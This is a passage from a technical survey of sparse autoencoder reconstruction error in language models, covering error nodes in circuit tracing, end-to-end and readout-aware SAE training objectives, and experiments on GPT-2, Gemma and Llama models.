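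Experiments on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B support the same conclusion. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with baselines in which some components stayed at or near their random starting values. In one baseline, every decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. If directions this close to random can score so well, projecting an error onto an SAE's own decoder vectors may reveal little about the features the model uses.

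An SAE can have an accurate decoder vector for a feature and still fail to represent it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model that stored 22 features in 8 dimensions. Each feature matched a dictionary vector with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90. But the matching dictionary feature never activated for 2 of the 22 in a well-trained SAE, or for 17 in a poorly trained one.

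Bal traces some of these failures to pairs of features with opposite directions. If the comparison ignores sign, a decoder vector for one feature also matches the other, but the encoder sets negative values to zero and so responds to only one. In the poorly trained SAE, other failures arose because the matching dictionary feature never ranked among the strongest few that a TopK encoder keeps. In GPT-2 Small, 7 of 83 concepts had a close match, and one of these 7 matches never activated when its concept was present. When the matching dictionary feature stays inactive, the original feature's whole contribution enters the error unless other decoder vectors rebuild it.

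### Error nodes in circuit analysis

Circuit analysis traces how features in one layer produce features in later layers and eventually the output. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) presents a method for doing this with SAE features. The resulting graph also includes nodes for SAE errors, which can show where the dictionary has left out something that matters.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes the method and applies it to a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies. The method calculates each node's indirect effect, which is how much changing the node's value changes the classifier's output, and keeps only the nodes with large effects. In the diagrams, rectangles are features and triangles are errors. A triangle marks a layer and token where something outside the dictionary influences the answer, but doesn't identify it. A fast approximation estimated the indirect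 effects accurately except in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

An error's effect on the final answer combines every path through the later layers, so to find out which later features it reaches, we need its direct connection to each of them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) calculates these connections for individual texts. It replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The error at each layer and token is the MLP's actual output minus the transcoder's prediction.

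For a given text, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their original values. Every direct path from one node to another is then linear. Let $K$ be the matrix that carries a change along these paths from the error's position to the position of a later feature $t$, and let $w_t$ be that feature's encoder vector. The connection from the error to the feature is

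$$A_{e \to t} = w_t^{\mathsf T} K e = r_t \cdot e, \qquad r_t = K^{\mathsf T} w_t$$

The vector $r_t$ is the local readout direction of feature $t$ for this text. The strength of the connection from an error to feature $t$ is therefore the error's projection onto $r_t$, which determines whether the error affects the feature. The connections into a feature from errors, earlier features and the text's tokens add up to the input that determines whether it becomes active.

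Suppose a feature becomes active when its input exceeds 2, and it receives 1.5 from earlier features, 0.4 from tokens and 0.6 from errors. Its total input is 2.5, so it is active. Without the errors it would receive 1.9 and stay inactive. An explanation of this text based only on dictionary features would wrongly imply that the later feature is inactive, even though the errors supply less than a quarter of its input.

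The share of influence that passes through error nodes depends on whether contributions of opposite sign are allowed to cancel. If one error node contributes +0.9 to a feature and another contributes −0.8, their net contribution is 0.1, but their absolute contributions sum to 1.7. The net contribution is appropriate for predicting whether the feature becomes active, while the absolute sum better indicates how much of the computation the dictionary does not describe.

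Ameisen and colleagues also ran an 18-layer model in which they replaced all the MLP outputs with transcoder predictions and did not add the errors back. With the largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of the test texts. They had chosen texts on which the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident, which makes the top token more likely to change. Adding the errors back reproduces the original output exactly. Together, the errors therefore matter, but we cannot tell from this test how they align with particular readouts, because errors at one layer also change the inputs to the next.

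The open-source library *circuit-tracer* calculates the direct effect of each error node on every active feature and output score, so it is practical to measure alignment across many texts. For each later feature, one could compare $(r_t \cdot e)^2$ with the values for covariance-matched random vectors of the same length. The comparison should include features that are inactive in the original run, since an error could also push one over its threshold.

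Because attention patterns are held fixed, these measurements leave out any effect that an error has on where the model attends. An error node also has no incoming connections, so the graph doesn't show where the error came from. Engels and colleagues found that SAE outputs from the preceding layer's components could each predict 6 to 10 per cent of an SAE's error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Adding connections from these outputs to the error node would explain some of the error, but the origin of most of it would still be unknown.

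### Splitting the error along a prediction direction

One can also separate the error by its direction relative to a readout instead of by its source. *ScopeSAE* does this for the dictionary whose reconstructions gave the correct next token more probability than the original activations did. It defines the readout as the gradient $g$ of the correct next token's log-probability, so the readout direction changes from token to token.

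The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 2,048 dimensions. The error was less aligned with the gradient than a random vector would be, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.0103 compared with 0.0176. If the similarities are roughly normally distributed, the alignment index is about 0.34, and only about 0.02 per cent of the error's power is parallel to the gradient.

*ScopeSAE* reports the next-token loss after adding each part back to the reconstruction:

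| Activation used | Next-token loss (nats) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 3.778 | – |
| Reconstruction plus parallel part | 3.667 | −0.111 |
| Reconstruction plus perpendicular part | 4.108 | +0.330 |

Restoring the tiny parallel part improved the predictions, so the SAE had lost some useful information along the readout. Restoring the rest made the predictions worse. The two changes add up to about +0.22, close to the 0.20 rise from restoring the full original activation.

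*ScopeSAE* concludes that its dictionary improves predictions by removing components at right angles to the prediction direction. But a component at right angles to the gradient can still affect the log-probability of the next token unless the error is very small. The change here was 0.330 nats, so these errors are too large for the gradient to describe. Adding the gradients of other likely tokens' scores, to make a four-dimensional subspace, gave much the same result, with changes of −0.128 and +0.351.

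*ScopeSAE* could also leak the answer, because it uses the actual next token to choose which layer's activation to replace. For each token, it calculates $g \cdot x$ at nine layers, standardises the results and replaces the activation at the layer with the highest value. The reconstructions typically lengthened the component along the gradient by 28 per cent and shortened the rest by 13 per cent. If $g \cdot x$ is positive, lengthening that component tends to make the correct token more likely, and the method favours layers where $g \cdot x$ is high.

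To check whether the improvement depended on leaked information about the actual next token, *ScopeSAE* repeated the training and evaluation with the model's own most likely token in its place. The reconstructions still lowered the loss, by 0.206 nats compared with 0.197 before, so the overall improvement does not require access to the actual next token. *ScopeSAE* does not report the same check for the split into parallel and perpendicular parts, which uses the actual next token a second time, in the gradient that defines the parallel part.

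In the repeated experiment, the loss fell by 0.469 nats where the model's original guess was right and rose by 0.167 nats where it was wrong. This suggests that the reconstructions mainly make the model more confident in its existing guess. When *ScopeSAE* fine-tuned the decoder to match the original output probabilities more closely, the improvement disappeared and the loss was 0.07 nats higher than with the original activations. The discarded components may include features that support competing tokens, which the model uses even when they make its prediction worse. A lower loss therefore doesn't prove that an SAE has removed only noise.

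### Distinguishing omitted features from noise

To tell omission from mimicry, one has to know when a feature is really present without relying on the SAE. Researchers could label texts for a property such as being in French, estimate its write direction $d$ from matched texts in two languages, and choose a later reader $r$ that responds to it. For each text, they would then calculate the apparent change in the feature:

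$$z = \frac{r \cdot e}{r \cdot d}$$

A positive $z$ means that the reader receives too little of the feature from the reconstruction. The different sources of error predict different patterns:

| Source of the error | Average $z$ when the feature is present | Average $z$ when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary lacks the feature | The feature's full strength | Zero |
| The SAE underestimates it by a tenth | A tenth of its strength | Zero |
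| The SAE switches it on wrongly | Zero | Negative |
| The error is unrelated to the feature | Some value | The same value |

Suppose the feature has a strength of 1 in every French text. If $z$ averages 0.4 in French texts and zero in the others, the reconstruction loses 40 per cent of the signal. If $z$ also varies among texts of each kind, with a standard deviation of 0.1, only this variation behaves like noise.

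An SAE always leaves the same error on the same activation, so repeating the same input, as neuroscientists do to measure noise, would show no variation. The closest equivalent is to hold the feature's strength constant while varying everything else about the text. The variance of $z$ is then 0.01 in the example, and it corresponds to the $\varepsilon$ of differential correlations, provided that $z$ changes in the same way for every reader of the feature.

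Correlated features can make noise look like an omission. Suppose a dictionary has learned "Christmas" but not "December". Wherever both words appear, the missing "December" leaves an error that may shift the reader for "Christmas". The values of $z$ would then be higher in texts about Christmas, even though the SAE represents Christmas fully. Comparing pairs of texts that differ only in whether they mention Christmas would reveal the mistake, because the missing "December" would affect both equally.

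The last step is to check whether each part of the error affects the model's behaviour. In the French example, one could add $0.4\,d$ to the reconstructions of French texts to restore the average lost signal, and separately add $(z - 0.4)\,d$ to remove the variation around it. If the first change brings the output probabilities much closer to the original and the second has little effect, the damage along this direction comes mainly from omitted signal.

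## Training dictionaries to keep error off the readouts

Ordinary SAE training doesn't specifically discourage error along the directions that later layers read. If the direction of the error matters, an objective that takes the readouts into account should move the error away from those directions and leave the model's output closer to the original. Changing the training objective can therefore test whether the direction matters.

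Suppose an SAE has to leave out one of two perpendicular features. The first has an average squared strength of 4 and the second of 1, but later layers amplify the second three times as much. Ordinary training drops the second feature, which leaves a squared error of 1 and a squared shift of 9 in the later readings. An objective based on the readings drops the first feature instead, which raises the squared error to 4 but reduces the squared shift to 4.

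### Training on the model's output

The most direct approach trains the SAE to preserve the model's predictions, without a loss term for reconstructing the activation. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) inserted the SAE's reconstruction into a frozen model and minimised the KL divergence between the resulting output and the model's original output, plus the usual penalty on feature strengths. They called an SAE trained this way an end-to-end SAE.

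In GPT-2 Small, end-to-end SAEs raised the next-token loss less than 45 per cent as much as ordinary SAEs with the same number of active features. A larger dictionary or twice as much training text did not noticeably improve the ordinary SAEs. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

Later components can receive wrong readings even when the KL divergence is low, because mistakes in different components can cancel out before the output. End-to-end SAEs changed the activations in later layers much more than ordinary SAEs did, and two training runs from different starting points learned quite different features. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a third type, which also minimises the squared error in every later layer. This kept the later activations almost as close to the originals as an ordinary SAE does, and separate runs learned similar features.

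They compared three SAEs at layer 6 that did similar damage to the model's predictions:

| Training objective | Active features per token | Rise in loss (nats) | Length of reconstruction relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at layer 6 | 69.4 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| Output KL | 27.5 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| Output KL and squared error in later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

The end-to-end reconstructions are less than a third as long as the original activations. Much of this error is harmless because the model rescales activations before reading them, but some of it matters because later layers add outputs of normal size to a residual stream that is now too small.

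At layer 10, Braun and colleagues found a clear case of error in a direction that hardly affects the output, even though the activations vary most in that direction. The third type of SAE reproduced this component almost perfectly at the first token, but at later tokens the correlation between the original and reconstructed values was only 0.26. When they replaced the component at all those tokens with values from other texts, the KL divergence was only 0.01, the lowest for any of the 30 largest principal components.

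The ordinary SAE reproduced the component faithfully and had a cluster of 593 features that pointed partly away from this direction, while the third type had 2 features in the same cluster. Ordinary training had evidently used part of the dictionary on a quantity whose exact value barely affects the model, as in the example with two features. This result covers one direction at one layer, but it shows that training on later effects can change where the error falls.

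Briefly fine-tuning on the output at the end of training gives much of the benefit of training on it from the start. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error, then fine-tuned them on an equal mixture of squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20 to 50 per cent of the rise in loss. On Gemma 2 2B, the short fine-tune matched or beat full training on the mixture when the SAE used 40, 80 or 160 features per token, but not when it used 20.

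Several small corrections worked about equally well, and combining them added little. Even a rank-2 adapter, which can change a weight matrix in only two independent ways, achieved more than half the benefit of fine-tuning the whole SAE. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a source of error that is easy to correct. That source could be error along a few strongly amplified directions, or a simpler fault such as feature strengths that are consistently too low.

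### Choosing features by their effect on the loss

A second early method keeps the squared-error objective but changes which features the SAE may use. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) began by adding isotropic random vectors to a model's activations. A vector's length only weakly predicted its effect on the next-token loss, and the effect could vary by as much as a factor of 1,000 depending on the vector's direction. An estimate based on the loss gradient predicted the effect better, especially in later layers and for small vectors.

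This finding is less informative about features than it may seem, because length would be a poor predictor of the change in loss even in a network without any features. For small vectors, that change depends only on the projection onto a single direction, the gradient, and about 1 in 100 random vectors has a projection less than a hundredth of the typical size. The KL divergence depends on many directions and should vary less. Still, the result confirms that errors of equal length can have very unequal effects on the loss.

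Olmo and colleagues used the gradient $g$ to choose the active features. If $z_i$ is the strength the encoder proposes for feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder vector, the feature's score is

$$z_i\,\bigl(1 + \beta\,|d_i \cdot g|\bigr)$$

The SAE keeps the features with the highest scores at their proposed strengths and sets the rest to zero. The product $z_i\,|d_i \cdot g|$ estimates how much the loss would change without the feature. Because $|d_i \cdot g|$ was typically 0.00002 or 0.00003, Olmo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100,000. Suppose two features have proposed strengths of 2 and 1.5, and their values of $|d_i \cdot g|$ are 0.00001 and 0.00004, so their scores are 4 and 7.5. If there is room for only one, this SAE keeps the weaker feature, while an ordinary one would keep the stronger.

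At layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, these gradient SAEs raised the loss slightly less than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active features, and their reconstruction error was similar. With 32 active features, 34 per cent of the dictionary was inactive, compared with 43 per cent for an ordinary SAE. Adding a gradient SAE feature's direction to an activation raised the probability of the tokens associated with that feature, on average, more than five times as much as doing the same with an ordinary SAE feature. Three human raters found the features of both types about equally interpretable.

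The method needs a gradient at inference as well as during training, although Olmo and colleagues noticed no significant computational overhead on GPT-2. A more serious problem is that the loss gradient depends on the actual next token, so the choice of features can leak information about that token into the reconstruction, as the choice of layer could in *ScopeSAE*. The score uses the size of $d_i \cdot g$ but not its sign, which limits the leak but does not rule it out. Olmo and colleagues also note that on an activation plateau, the gradient may poorly predict the effects of larger changes.

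### Equal error, different readouts

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, from July 2026, proves that squared error and sparsity do not determine which readouts survive. Its readers are ridge regressions, which are linear predictors with a penalty on large weights. Let the rows of $X$ be the activations from $n$ texts, and let the list $y$ contain the value of some property for each text. The best ridge predictions are $K_X y$, where

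$$K_X = X\,(X^{\mathsf T}X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}$$

and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The matrix $K_X$ is the ridge-prediction operator. It converts any list of targets into the best predictions available from these activations. Putting the reconstructions $\hat{X}$ in place of $X$ gives a second operator, and the damage to a particular readout is $\|K_X y - K_{\hat{X}}\,y\|^2$.

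Two texts and two dimensions are enough for the proof. Suppose the original activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Reconstruction A changes the first to (1.5, 0) and leaves the second unchanged, while reconstruction B changes the second to (0, 1.5) and leaves the first unchanged. Both have a squared error of 0.25 and use one feature per text. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a reader fitted to pick out the first text scores it 0.5 from the original activations, 0.69 from A and 0.5 from B. A reader fitted to pick out the second text scores it 0.5 from the original activations, 0.5 from A and 0.69 from B.

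Each reconstruction preserves the readout that the other distorts, and the average damage is the same. This pattern would also hold for fixed readers. For example, a reader along the first axis would get a value 0.5 too high from A and the correct value from B.

The training method adds to the squared error a second term that measures how much the ridge predictions change for random targets. Random targets weight every readout equally, so we should not expect this term to change how the SAE ranks directions. In a simplified version of the problem, which limits the reconstruction's rank instead of its sparsity, omitting a direction with total squared activation $s$ adds $s$ to the squared error and $[s/(s+n\lambda)]^2$ to the readout term. If $n\lambda = 1$, omitting a direction with $s = 100$ adds 100 to the squared error and 0.98 to the readout term, while omitting one with $s = 1$ adds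 1 and 0.25. The gap is much narrower in the readout term, but omitting the weaker direction still adds less error, so it is still dropped first.

Changing the order requires favouring some targets over others. In an experiment with synthetic data, the objective gave extra weight to readouts of a group of weak features. The median distortion of these readouts fell from 0.176 to 0.133, and reconstruction was no worse.

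The main language-model experiment used random targets. It compared three pairs of SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 16,384 features and about 32 active per token. The two SAEs in each pair had the same starting weights and training text. The new objective reduced readout distortion by 10.6 to 11.4 per cent and reconstruction error by 0.06 to 0.31 per cent. In an earlier run with a larger weight on the readout term, distortion fell by 24 per cent, but reconstruction error rose by 7 per cent.

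Between 67 and 69 per cent of random targets were noticeably better preserved, and 9 to 10 per cent were noticeably worse preserved. The targets that improved in one pair of SAEs were hardly more likely than others to improve in the next. About 32.7 per cent improved in all three pairs, compared with 31.8 per cent expected if the pairs were independent. There is therefore little reason to think that ordinary SAEs consistently preserve one particular set of readouts poorly.

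### Refitted readers and frozen readers

All these distortion figures are for readers refitted to the reconstructions, but the network's own readers are frozen. If a reconstruction swaps the two coordinates of every activation, refitting swaps a reader's weights to match, and the reader predicts exactly as well as before. The network's frozen readers would instead receive each other's input. A reconstruction can therefore have zero distortion for refitted readers and still severely damage the model, so the method keeps squared error in its objective.

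To test the effect on frozen readers, the study put the reconstructions into GPT-2 and ran it on 2,048 passages of ordinary text. The criterion, set in advance, was that the average KL divergence should be at most 1 per cent higher than with the ordinary SAE. All three pairs met it, with KL divergence 1.0 to 2.6 per cent lower. This improvement is small beside the 11 per cent reduction in distortion, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

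The new SAEs did worse on one task, indirect-object identification, which requires the model to work out who receives something. For example, after "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom passed the bill to", the correct next word is "Anna". The unmodified model was right on 99.7 per cent of the test prompts. Its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new reconstructions than with the ordinary ones, and the difference was statistically significant in every pair.

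Few tokens in ordinary text depend on this skill, so an average over such text can improve while the skill deteriorates. One possible explanation is that some error moved onto the readout directions this task relies on. One could check this by computing $r^{\mathsf T}Mr$ for the input weights of the relevant attention heads, using each SAE's errors on the task's prompts. If the explanation is right, these heads should receive more error power from the new SAE than from the ordinary one.

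### Removing the readout's gains

Xiao and Wilson compared two SAEs trained on the same data. The first was trained to reconstruct token scores, so it minimised the weighted error described earlier, in which each direction counts in proportion to the square of its gain. For the second, they divided out the gains so that every direction counted equally. Both versions of the data contain the same information, because each can be converted exactly into the other, so any difference between the SAEs must come from training.

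The first experiment used synthetic data made from 16 known factors in 8 dimensions, with two active in each sample. Recovery was the average cosine similarity between each factor and the learned direction matched to it. Recovery was higher without the gains, and the difference grew as the gains became less equal. When the largest gain was 3, 10, 30 and 100 times the smallest (the condition number), recovery with the gains was 0.855, 0.744, 0.633 and 0.506, compared with 0.913 without them in every case.

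In that experiment, the factors existed before the readout scaled them. Xiao and Wilson then generated factors directly in the scaled coordinates, still with a condition number of 100, and the advantage reversed. Recovery was 0.836 with the gains and 0.482 without them. An SAE did best when trained in the coordinates where the factors were generated. Nobody knows which coordinates these are in a language model, so very unequal gains alone don't justify removing them.

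Whitening, which rescales the data according to its own variances and correlations, was better than removing the gains at activating the right factors in 34 of 36 comparisons.

Xiao and Wilson also ran a control to separate the effect of the objective from the rest of training. With a condition number of 100 and factors generated before scaling, recovery in this experiment was 0.484 with the gains and 0.818 without them. When they left the gains in the SAE's input but removed them from the error measure, recovery was 0.628. Changing the error measure therefore produced less than half of the improvement. The rest depended on how the scale of the encoder's input affected learning. Training with an objective that accounts for readouts may therefore not put the error where the objective alone would suggest.

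### The same trade in language models

Xiao and Wilson repeated the comparison on three small language models, with three text collections and two sparsity levels. In all 18 settings, the SAEs trained without the gains explained more of the variance in the unscaled data. In 17 of them, the SAEs trained on token scores explained more of the variance in those scores. The averages for each model were:

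| Model | Condition number | Effect of removing gains on unscaled explained variance | Effect on explained variance of token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 14.4 | +0.009 | −0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 22.6 | +0.022 | −0.006 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 79.4 | +0.057 | −0.027 |

The unembedding in these models reads every dimension of the final activation, so removing its gains gives a rotated copy of that activation. Rotation does not change squared error, so an SAE trained on this copy is in principle equivalent to an ordinary SAE. The table can therefore be read as comparing ordinary training with training that accounts for the output readout. Accounting for the readout reduced error in the directions the readout amplifies most but increased it elsewhere.

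However, the effect on the token scores was small. SAEs trained on the rotated copy should have performed as well as those trained on the ordinary activation, but they explained 0.005 to 0.009 more of the variance in the token scores because the training algorithm is sensitive to the choice of coordinates. This difference is about as large as the effect of the gains in Qwen2.5 and larger than the effect in Qwen3. The effect of counting the readout was clearly larger than this difference only in SmolLM2, where the gains are most unequal.

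The result was the opposite in networks trained to play two games, where SAEs trained directly on the action scores were worse at reconstructing them. With the gains removed, the SAEs reconstructed more of the variance in the action scores, 0.914 instead of 0.880 in a bargaining game and 0.864 instead of 0.765 in a card game.

Limited training may be part of the reason. In a separate test on Qwen2.5, with a readout restricted to six emotion labels, removing the gains gave an advantage of 0.020 after 60 passes through the data but only 0.0016 after 1,000. An SAE can have an advantage after a fixed amount of training because it learns faster, without ending up with less error on the readout.

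### Whether the features improve

Reducing error on the readouts does not necessarily bring the dictionary's features closer to the ones the model uses. Braun and colleagues found some encouraging evidence in an automated test, which rated the features of their third type of SAE about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs at equal sparsity, and more interpretable at two of three layers when the SAEs degraded the model's predictions by similar amounts. But more interpretable features do not necessarily influence the model more, and adding end-to-end features to activations in GPT-2 had no larger effect than adding ordinary ones.

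Fine-tuning on the output had mixed effects on the features. In Karvonen's tests, it made SAEs trained with a penalty on feature strengths better at detecting concepts with single features and at changing one attribute of a city without changing others. It also made them worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier.

Preserving linear readouts showed no sign of concentrating concepts in fewer features. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* compared two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M by using five features at a time from each to detect labelled concepts from 60 families. The SAE trained to preserve readouts scored 0.004 lower, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This difference is tiny and comes from a single pair of SAEs.

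Xiao and Wilson's results are a stronger warning because they include a baseline with no dictionary. Xiao and Wilson detected labels, such as the emotion of a text, using either the best single SAE feature or the best single coordinate of the SAE's training data. In all 18 settings, the raw coordinate did better than the average SAE trained without the gains, even though that SAE had better unscaled reconstruction. In one steering test, learned directions beat the best alternative by about 8 per cent of the largest possible effect, but most other steering tests showed no clear advantage.

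Another method removes weakly read directions before training. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) averaged the Jacobian from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B to its last layer over 1,000 prompts. Of the 2,304 directions, they kept the 1,536 with the highest gains and counted error only on those. Even without an SAE, discarding the other directions made concepts easier to detect in one set of benchmarks. Combined with a new type of SAE, the method helped slightly when very few features were available and had no apparent benefit when there were more.

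Averaging the Jacobian may discard directions that matter. If a direction raises a token's score in half of the texts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its average gain is zero, even though it affects the output in every text. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues acknowledge that the directions they discard may be relevant in some contexts.
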